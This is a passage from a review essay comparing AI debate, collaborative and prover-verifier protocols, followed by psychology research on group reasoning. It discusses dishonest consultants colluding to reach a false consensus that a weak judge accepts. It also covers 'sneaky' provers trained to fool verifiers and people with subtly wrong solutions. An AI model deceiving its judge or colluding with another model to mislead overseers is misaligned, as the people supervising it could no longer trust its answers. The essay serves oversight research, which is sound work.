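Precision is the share of flagged answers that really contain a mistake, and recall is the share of mistakes that the method flags. F2 gives more weight to recall, which is reasonable if missing a mistake is harmful. But about 62% of the GPT-4 answers contained a mistake, so a program that flagged every answer would have an average F2 of about 89%, higher than ColMAD's best average of 86.3% in the main comparison.

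The published scores are detailed enough to calculate how many answers each method flagged. The table below covers the 140 mathematics problems, 87 of which contained mistakes. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B were the debaters, and GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

| Method | Answers flagged | Mistakes found (of 87) | Good answers accepted (of 53) | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 140 | 87 | 0 | 89.1% |
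| GPT-4o-mini alone | 129 | 85 | 9 | 89.1% |
| ColMAD | 135 | 87 | 5 | 90.1% |
| Competitive debate | 84 | 56 | 25 | 64.8% |

With ColMAD, the judge found every mistake but flagged nearly every answer. With competitive debate, the judge missed 31 mistakes but accepted five times as many good answers, and its flags were correct slightly more often (67% compared with 64%). On this task and with these models, most of the 25-point difference in F2 came from how readily the judge reported a mistake.

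Collaboration had a larger advantage with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. By the same calculation, ColMAD classified 75% of the mathematics problems correctly, compared with 56% for competitive debate. But DeepSeek-R1 classified 80% correctly on its own, so a developer would have done better to use its answers directly.

Chen and colleagues also had an independent rater check the models' claims on questions where the two models disagreed. ColMAD had the largest share of supported claims, and competitive debate had the largest share of contradicted ones. This suggests that instructions to compete can encourage distortion, and it is better evidence for that than the F2 scores are. The effect on verdicts varied, though. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama as debaters, competitive debate had an average F2 of 56% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 80% when Llama was, while ColMAD scored 86% with either judge.

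### Models that do not cooperate

Both protocols tell models to seek the truth and depend on them doing so. Debate was proposed for models that may not be honest. Exposing a lie helps a debater win, so even a dishonest debater has an incentive to expose the lies it notices. A dishonest model has no such incentive when it collaborates, and telling it to be honest doesn't create one.

In disagreement resolution, a dishonest consultant could defend a wrong answer and never concede. If its partner switches answers as readily as GPT-4o did, the two will soon agree on the wrong answer. Two dishonest consultants could agree on it immediately. In either case, the judge receives an answer that neither consultant disputes, and GPT-4o-mini accepted almost every such answer.

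Jiang and colleagues state that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. This seems too generous to disagreement resolution, since the zero-sum reward in debate gives each model a reason to break any agreement they make to deceive the judge. They do warn that partners may reach a false consensus. In their experiment, this happened often even without any intention to deceive, and it accounted for most of the wrong verdicts.

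Supporters of collaboration can reply that an opponent's motive to expose lies helps only if the judge can tell when a lie has been exposed. With a weak judge, a critic can also gain by attacking true answers, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did when its critiques had no length limit. Debate made the weakest model judge tested by Carro and colleagues much less accurate.

This reply weakens the case for debate with a weak judge, but it doesn't make collaboration safe when the models are untrustworthy. Disagreement resolution can work with a less capable judge because it relies more on the consultants. That may be sensible when the consultants are honest but make different mistakes. If they might be dishonest, however, the judge provides little supervision, because the verdict hardly depends on the judge.

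### Neither protocol has been trained

Jiang et al. and Chen et al. tested their protocols only by prompting models, and left training to future work. Other researchers have trained models to cooperate, as Park et al. did with discussion teams, but without a weaker judge that had to decide which model to believe.

Training the consultants would require a reward, and the obvious choices have problems. Rewarding agreement would teach them to agree quickly, whether or not they were right. Rewarding them jointly for the judge's approval would be little better at teaching them to resolve disagreements correctly. As judge, GPT-4o-mini rejected only two of the 607 answers they agreed on, so correct and incorrect agreements would have earned nearly the same reward.

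Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding each message for the information it adds about the correct answer. The trainer could estimate this from how much the message raises the judge's confidence in that answer. A message that raised the judge's confidence from 50% to 70% would earn the model a reward, even if it conceded a mistake. But the trainer would have to know the correct answer, as with a shared truth reward.

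### Helpful and misleading provers

Researchers have trained models with prover-verifier games, which combine cooperation and opposition. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a version in which the same prover plays two roles. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

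The helpful prover and the verifier can both succeed, while the sneaky prover succeeds only by fooling the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues consider the set-up closer to consultancy than to debate because the two provers never reply to each other and the verifier sees one solution at a time. It also has a different goal from debate, which is to make a strong model's solutions easy for a weaker model or a person to check.

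Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier learns to tell correct school mathematics solutions from incorrect ones, including ones that provers wrote in earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning then trains the prover to convince the new verifier. Both start each round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds.

The most successful reward compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, which average 1. The first solution scores 2 above the average, so in the helpful role it earns 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, it earns −2 if it is correct and 2 if it is wrong. The other three each earn −1 because they don't score above average. The trainer needs the correct answers to compute this reward and to train the verifier.

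Kirchner and colleagues compared the helpful prover with one rewarded only for correct answers. The latter became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The helpful prover answered more problems correctly than the original model, and its solutions stayed as easy to judge. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax.

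The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds, and people found them harder to spot. This finding comes from a pilot study whose researchers reported flaws in its design. If it is right, the training also produces a model that is better at misleading people, and a developer would have to keep that model separate from the helpful version.

The verifier also became harder to exploit. To test this, the researchers trained new provers solely to convince it, and counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. Verifiers whose initial training used a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round. Verifiers ten times as large resisted this and the other attacks tested for at least 8,000 training steps in every round after the initial one.

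This answers part of the objection about dishonest models, because training exposes the verifier to deliberate deception. The protection covers only attacks similar to those the researchers tried, and they don't claim it covers every prover. It also depends on the verifier's size. A verifier much smaller than the prover made training unstable, while one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

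### Newer versions

Two later designs keep the helpful and sneaky roles but change what they do. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) separate solving a problem from explaining the solution. They first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A faithful translator rewrites each solution to convince the verifier while keeping the solver's answer, and a sneaky translator tries to make a wrong answer convincing. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for an unusually convincing explanation, which discourages it from disguising the mistake.

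On 1,024 new school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the faithful translator's versions were right 56.9% of the time. A prover trained with Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached 22.3%. The new method therefore avoided nearly all of the loss in accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the explanations easier to check. They used small, older models, and suggest that the original game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing the proof.

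The translator does not improve the solver's reasoning, because the solver never changes. If reasoning and explaining are separate skills, as this result suggests, training a model to convince a judge could also improve its explanations without improving its answers.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies the idea to a system that searches for evidence and then either answers a question or declines to answer. The helpful searcher looks for evidence that the answering model will accept. The sneaky searcher finds evidence that is sufficient but noisy or difficult, to try to make the answering model wrongly decline. It opposes the answering model without having to defend a falsehood.

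In a simplified version of this game, the answering model accepts evidence up to some level of difficulty. The helpful searcher chooses the easiest sufficient evidence, while the sneaky searcher chooses the hardest. The sneaky searcher therefore keeps exposing cases in which the model is too cautious. A trainer could use such an opponent to find a model's weaknesses without rewarding any model for persuading a judge of something untrue.

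## What do people gain from arguing to win and from reasoning together?

Psychologists have tested both competition and cooperation on people, often by comparing how well they solve problems alone and in groups. Much of this research concerns Mercier and Sperber's theory, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to argue. By reasoning, they mean consciously considering the reasons for a conclusion rather than reaching it by intuition. Reedi and colleagues cited this theory to explain why persuasion might teach language models to reason.

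Their explanation starts from the problem that people depend on what others tell them, but a speaker may gain by misleading them. A listener who believed only trusted sources would miss a lot of useful information. An untrusted speaker can therefore give reasons, which the listener can check against what they already believe. Speakers benefit from finding persuasive arguments, and listeners from telling good arguments from bad ones.

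Mercier and Sperber think that confirmation bias, which psychologists usually treat as a flaw, suits the purpose of reasoning. Someone who wants to persuade should look for arguments that support their own view and undermine the other person's. Mercier and Sperber expect much less bias when people evaluate arguments with no position of their own to defend.

This lets a group divide the work. Each member makes the best case for one answer and the others test it, so nobody has to be impartial about their own idea. Mercier and Sperber expect this to work when people "disagree but have a common interest in the truth". Their theory therefore requires people to disagree, but not to want to win. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) discuss a later version of the theory in which reason has a second social function, justification.

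### Four cards

The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. E might have an odd number on the back, and 7 might have a vowel, so you need to turn over both. K doesn't matter because the rule doesn't cover consonants, and 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its back. People often choose E and 4 instead of E and 7.

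People seem to pick the cards that match the words of the rule. If the rule changes to "if there is a vowel on one side, there is not an even number on the other", they still tend to choose E and 4. Now only a vowel with an even number would break the rule, so that choice is correct. According to Mercier and Sperber, people form this first answer by intuition and then use reasoning to justify it.

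About 10% of people solve the original version of the Wason selection task alone. When Moshman and Geil (1998) gave it to small groups, 75% of the groups solved it. Later experiments also found improvements, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another.

Some groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members started with. One person might see that the 4 is useless while another notices that the 7 could break the rule. If each person has a 10% chance of solving the problem alone, a group of five contains at least one solver with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%, and a group of six with probability 47%. Both figures are well below 75%, so the result can't be explained only by members who knew the answer convincing the others. That could explain most of the 63% result, because when 20% of people can solve the problem alone, a group of four would contain a solver 59% of the time.

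Mercier and Sperber also consider whether group members just follow whoever seems cleverest. In transcripts of the discussions, most people changed their answer only once they were convinced it was wrong. General intelligence would have been a poor guide anyway, since it correlates at only 0.33 with success on the task. Greater effort doesn't seem to be the explanation either, because paying people for correct answers generally doesn't improve their reasoning.

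Many group experiments test people three times: first alone, then in a group, and then alone again. The last test shows whether members understood the solution or only went along with it. The large gains come from problems whose correct answer people can demonstrate to one another, while Mercier and Sperber describe group results on other kinds of task as very mixed.

Group discussion mainly helps people reject bad answers. In experiments, group members first propose the same wrong answers they give when working alone. Mercier and Sperber conclude that a shared interest in the truth improves how people evaluate arguments, but isn't enough to make the arguments they produce correct.

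### Can people judge arguments fairly?

In a commentary published alongside the 2011 paper, Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran argue that the success of groups fits poorly with a theory in which reasoning serves persuasion. If people reason to persuade, discussion should make them better at defending what they already believe rather than more willing to change their minds. Drawing on the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they suggest instead that reasoning is a private version of conversation that people use to reach better conclusions.

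Mercier and Sperber reply that their theory was always about listeners as well as speakers. Arguments would be useless if nobody could evaluate them, so people must also have evolved to change their minds for good reasons. They add that the conversational form of private thought supports their view, because a programmer designing a system to reason alone would not need to give it two sides.

This reply answers the objection only if people evaluate arguments well. In one experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, students considered a proposal for a new final exam. Among students the exam would affect, strong arguments, such as statistics showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had taken one, were much more persuasive than weak ones, such as a student's complaint. Another commentary pointed out that researchers in this field choose their strong and weak arguments by first testing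 them on people. That makes the result partly circular, although it is easy to see why the admissions statistics are better evidence.

People judge evidence much less fairly when they already have a strong opinion. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost identical methods but reached opposite conclusions. Participants consistently rated the study that contradicted their opinion as much more poorly conducted.

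Mercier and Sperber say that these participants were mostly producing counterarguments, even though the researchers had asked them for an evaluation. Other experiments support this explanation by showing that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with and use most of the extra time to look for flaws. But the explanation makes the theory harder to test. If researchers can reclassify any biased evaluation as argument production, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the claim that people evaluate arguments well.

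Mercier and Sperber also accept that people with an opinion to defend treat opposing arguments as something to rebut. In their view, people judge without bias when they "are after the truth rather than trying to win a debate". Their theory therefore gives little reason to expect two committed opponents to learn from each other, although an impartial listener might learn from both.

A persuasive speaker can also be wrong. Opfer and Sloutsky discuss experiments in which children had to decide, for example, whether the amount of water changes when someone pours it into a taller glass. Children who understood that it stays the same persuaded those who didn't, but they were also more confident. On science problems that often cause misconceptions, the children who were wrong tended to be more confident, and their classmates found them more persuasive. People may agree on the right answer more reliably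 with the four cards because anyone can check the solution once they have heard it.

Khlentzos and Stevenson offer another explanation for the card results. The rule may be ambiguous to people used to everyday statements. "If Ralph has a credit card, he buys tickets with it" can be true even if he owns four cards and uses only one, but "If Sue has a pet, she feeds it" is false if she feeds her goldfish and starves her kittens. A person who interprets the card rule like the first sentence might look for one example that fits it. Discussion could help by exposing people to other interpretations, more possible answers and the reasons for them. That benefit wouldn't show that reasoning evolved for argument.

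### Disagreement

Discussion doesn't help much if everyone starts with the same opinion. Each person can find new arguments for it that nobody challenges, and the group often ends up with a more extreme version of its original view. When members disagree, discussion often makes their views less extreme.

Disagreeing with a claim can sometimes help people even if they don't discuss it. One variation of the card task used rules of the form "all members of group A are Y", where Y was a positive or negative stereotype. When the stereotype was negative, participants in group A had a reason to want the rule to be false. More than 50% of them chose the right cards, compared with less than 20% of participants in the other conditions, apparently because they wanted to find a counterexample and so looked for one.

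It also matters who proposed the claim. In another of Wason's tasks, the experimenter tells participants that the sequence 2, 4, 6 follows a rule. They try to identify the rule by proposing other sequences of three numbers and learning whether each one fits. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers in ascending order" will typically try 8, 10, 12. If the real rule is just "ascending numbers", this sequence also fits, so the participant doesn't discover the mistake. Trying 3, 5, 9 would reveal the mistake.

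Fewer than one in ten people manage to disprove their own hypothesis, even when the experimenter tells them to try. More people try when the hypothesis comes from someone else, and they give it up more easily. Mercier and Sperber report a similar effect when a hypothesis comes from a minority member of a group.

A group whose members agree could appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups came up with more solutions, and more original ones, when someone really held a minority opinion than when a devil's advocate argued for it. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of further arguments for their original view.

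People may take a real dissenter more seriously because that person has risked the group's disapproval. They may also assume that someone playing a role has no real doubts to answer. These experiments measured the number, direction and originality of people's ideas, so they don't show that groups with a real dissenter are more often correct. They do suggest that the benefit of hearing opposing arguments depends partly on whether listeners think the speaker believes them.

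### The will to win

In a later review of research on collaborative reasoning, Moshman concludes that small groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less so. He emphasises respect for reasons and for other people, as well as the group's size and how well it functions. An experiment that directly compared arguing to win with reasoning together found no harm from competition, although Moshman's review might suggest that there would be some.

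In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) had some participants solve the card task in cooperative groups. Others took part in competitive auctions, where participants' financial interests could conflict. People learned about as much from the auctions as from the group discussions, and in both conditions what they learned helped them with new reasoning problems.

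This experiment is unusually relevant because it compares competition with cooperation and tests transfer. But bidders in an auction compete for money and don't need to persuade anyone. The researchers attribute the learning to feedback about payoffs and pooled information. People can learn what others think from their bids, and can discover their own mistakes from their payoffs. A debater who wins with a bad argument gets no such correction. The experiment therefore shows that selfish incentives needn't prevent people from learning, but it doesn't show that trying to win an argument helps people learn.

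Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015), in *Arguing to Agree*, asked some participants to persuade a partner about capital punishment and others to reach a consensus with theirs. Each participant then wrote an essay defending their own opinion. Those who had sought consensus were more likely to mention claims that challenged their position and to reconcile those claims with it. They also made more use of points their partner had raised.

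Both groups had talked to a partner about the same subject, so the difference probably comes from their goals. Participants wrote the essays alone, so the essays test what they took away from the discussion. However, the essays were about the same subject as the discussions, so the study can't show whether participants would treat a new subject more fairly. It also measured how they handled opposing views and not whether their conclusions were correct, which would be hard to define for capital punishment.

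In *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2017) had people discuss controversial topics online either to win or to learn from each other. Afterwards, those who had argued to win were more inclined to think that the question had one objectively correct answer.

Believing that a question has a correct answer, as some questions do, is different from refusing to reconsider one's own answer. This result therefore doesn't show that competition makes people closed-minded, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The study also didn't measure how well participants reasoned or test them on another task.

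David and Roger Johnson developed constructive controversy, a classroom method that combines assigned sides with a shared goal. A group of four students splits into two pairs, and each pair prepares the case for one side. The pairs present their cases and criticise each other's, then argue for the opposite side. Finally, all four stop defending a side and write a joint conclusion based on the best evidence from both.

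The Johnsons compare constructive controversy with debate and concurrence-seeking. In debate, students also defend assigned positions, but a judge decides who argued best. In concurrence-seeking, students avoid disagreement and try to settle on an answer quickly. In their reviews of the experiments, the Johnsons report higher achievement and better reasoning with constructive controversy than with either alternative.

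The comparison with concurrence-seeking suggests that cooperation works better when it includes real criticism. The comparison with debate is harder to interpret, because students in a constructive controversy also argue both sides and write a joint conclusion. Either activity might explain the advantage even if competing did no harm. Presenting the opposing case, for example, requires a student to understand it. Students who did better on the material they discussed would also not necessarily reason better about something else.

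Assigned disagreement may work well under the conditions of constructive controversy, even though a single devil's advocate is a poor substitute for a real dissenter. All the students have assigned roles, so nobody can dismiss one person as the only one pretending. They also prepare their cases and later have to decide what they really think.

### Preparation and practice

Preparing to defend a side can make people argue one-sidedly. In an experiment that Wolfe describes in his commentary, participants wrote essays for or against an unpopular proposal and could read online texts from both sides. Many left the opposing side out of their essays, and did so just as often when they disagreed with the position they were defending. They had looked at texts from both sides, so they must have left out arguments they had read.

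Writing one-sided arguments was also a poor way to persuade. In other experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, readers rated arguments more highly when the writer presented and rebutted the other side's case. Short tutorials reduced the one-sidedness, which seems to depend partly on what people believe makes a good argument. Someone who wants to win could therefore learn to deal with objections, if only because doing so is more persuasive. These findings count against Mercier and Sperber's suggestion that one-sided arguments serve the goal of persuasion, although people in conversation, unlike essay writers, can wait for an objection before answering it.

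Competitive school debate gives students long practice at arguing to win. In policy debate, teams research a government policy, argue for and against it in different rounds, and try to convince a judge. Schueler and Larned (2023), in *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-Going*, studied debaters in Boston's public schools, many of whom came from low-income families. Joining debate raised their English language arts test scores by an estimated 0.13 standard deviations, which the researchers equate with about two thirds of what an average student learns in ninth grade. The gains were larger for analytical skills than for more routine ones, and the students who had been doing worst before joining improved most.

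Students chose whether to join debate, so debaters may have differed from their classmates from the start. Schueler and Larned deal with this by comparing each student's scores before and after joining. If a debater scored 0.3 standard deviations above a classmate before joining and 0.43 above afterwards, only the increase of 0.13 counts towards the effect of debate. This removes differences that stay constant, such as a family's long-standing interest in education, but not changes that happen around the time a student joins. A student who becomes more ambitious might join the debate team and also start reading more, and the estimated effect of debate would then include any gains from the extra reading.

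Even if debate caused the whole improvement, competition might not have been the reason. Debaters read a lot of difficult material, work with a coach and a partner, and practise speaking. The desire to win may motivate them to do this work. That would be a benefit of competition, but it would come from the extra work and not from anything an opponent taught them. The study still provides some evidence of transfer, at least to a closely related subject, because the reading tests measure a skill outside debate.

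Kuhn reports clearer evidence that practice with opponents improves how people argue alone. She and her colleagues had middle-school students debate important issues electronically over several months. The students could reread the transcripts, and they did exercises reflecting on what both sides had written. At first, most explained their own view and gave little attention to the other side. With practice, they began to identify weaknesses in their opponents' claims, and later to sustain long exchanges of criticism and rebuttal.

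The students then wrote essays alone on a new topic. Their essays were better than those of a carefully matched group from the same school, and more often covered the strengths and weaknesses of both sides. They were also more aware that a good argument needs evidence, and looked for information to support their own arguments.

Mercier and Sperber reply that many training studies measure people's knowledge about arguments more than their basic ability to argue. They compare this to grammar, since people can speak a language fluently without being able to identify a verb. This is a fair response to tests that ask students to label the parts of an argument, but it is less convincing for essays on a new topic, in which students had to use what they had learned. Kuhn's students also had much more practice than participants in most experiments, who typically argue for a few minutes with a stranger.

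The programme combined opposition with months of writing and reflection, so it doesn't show how much the students gained from having an opponent. A partner who kept asking for evidence might have taught them to expect the same objections. The essays also don't show how often the students' conclusions were right.
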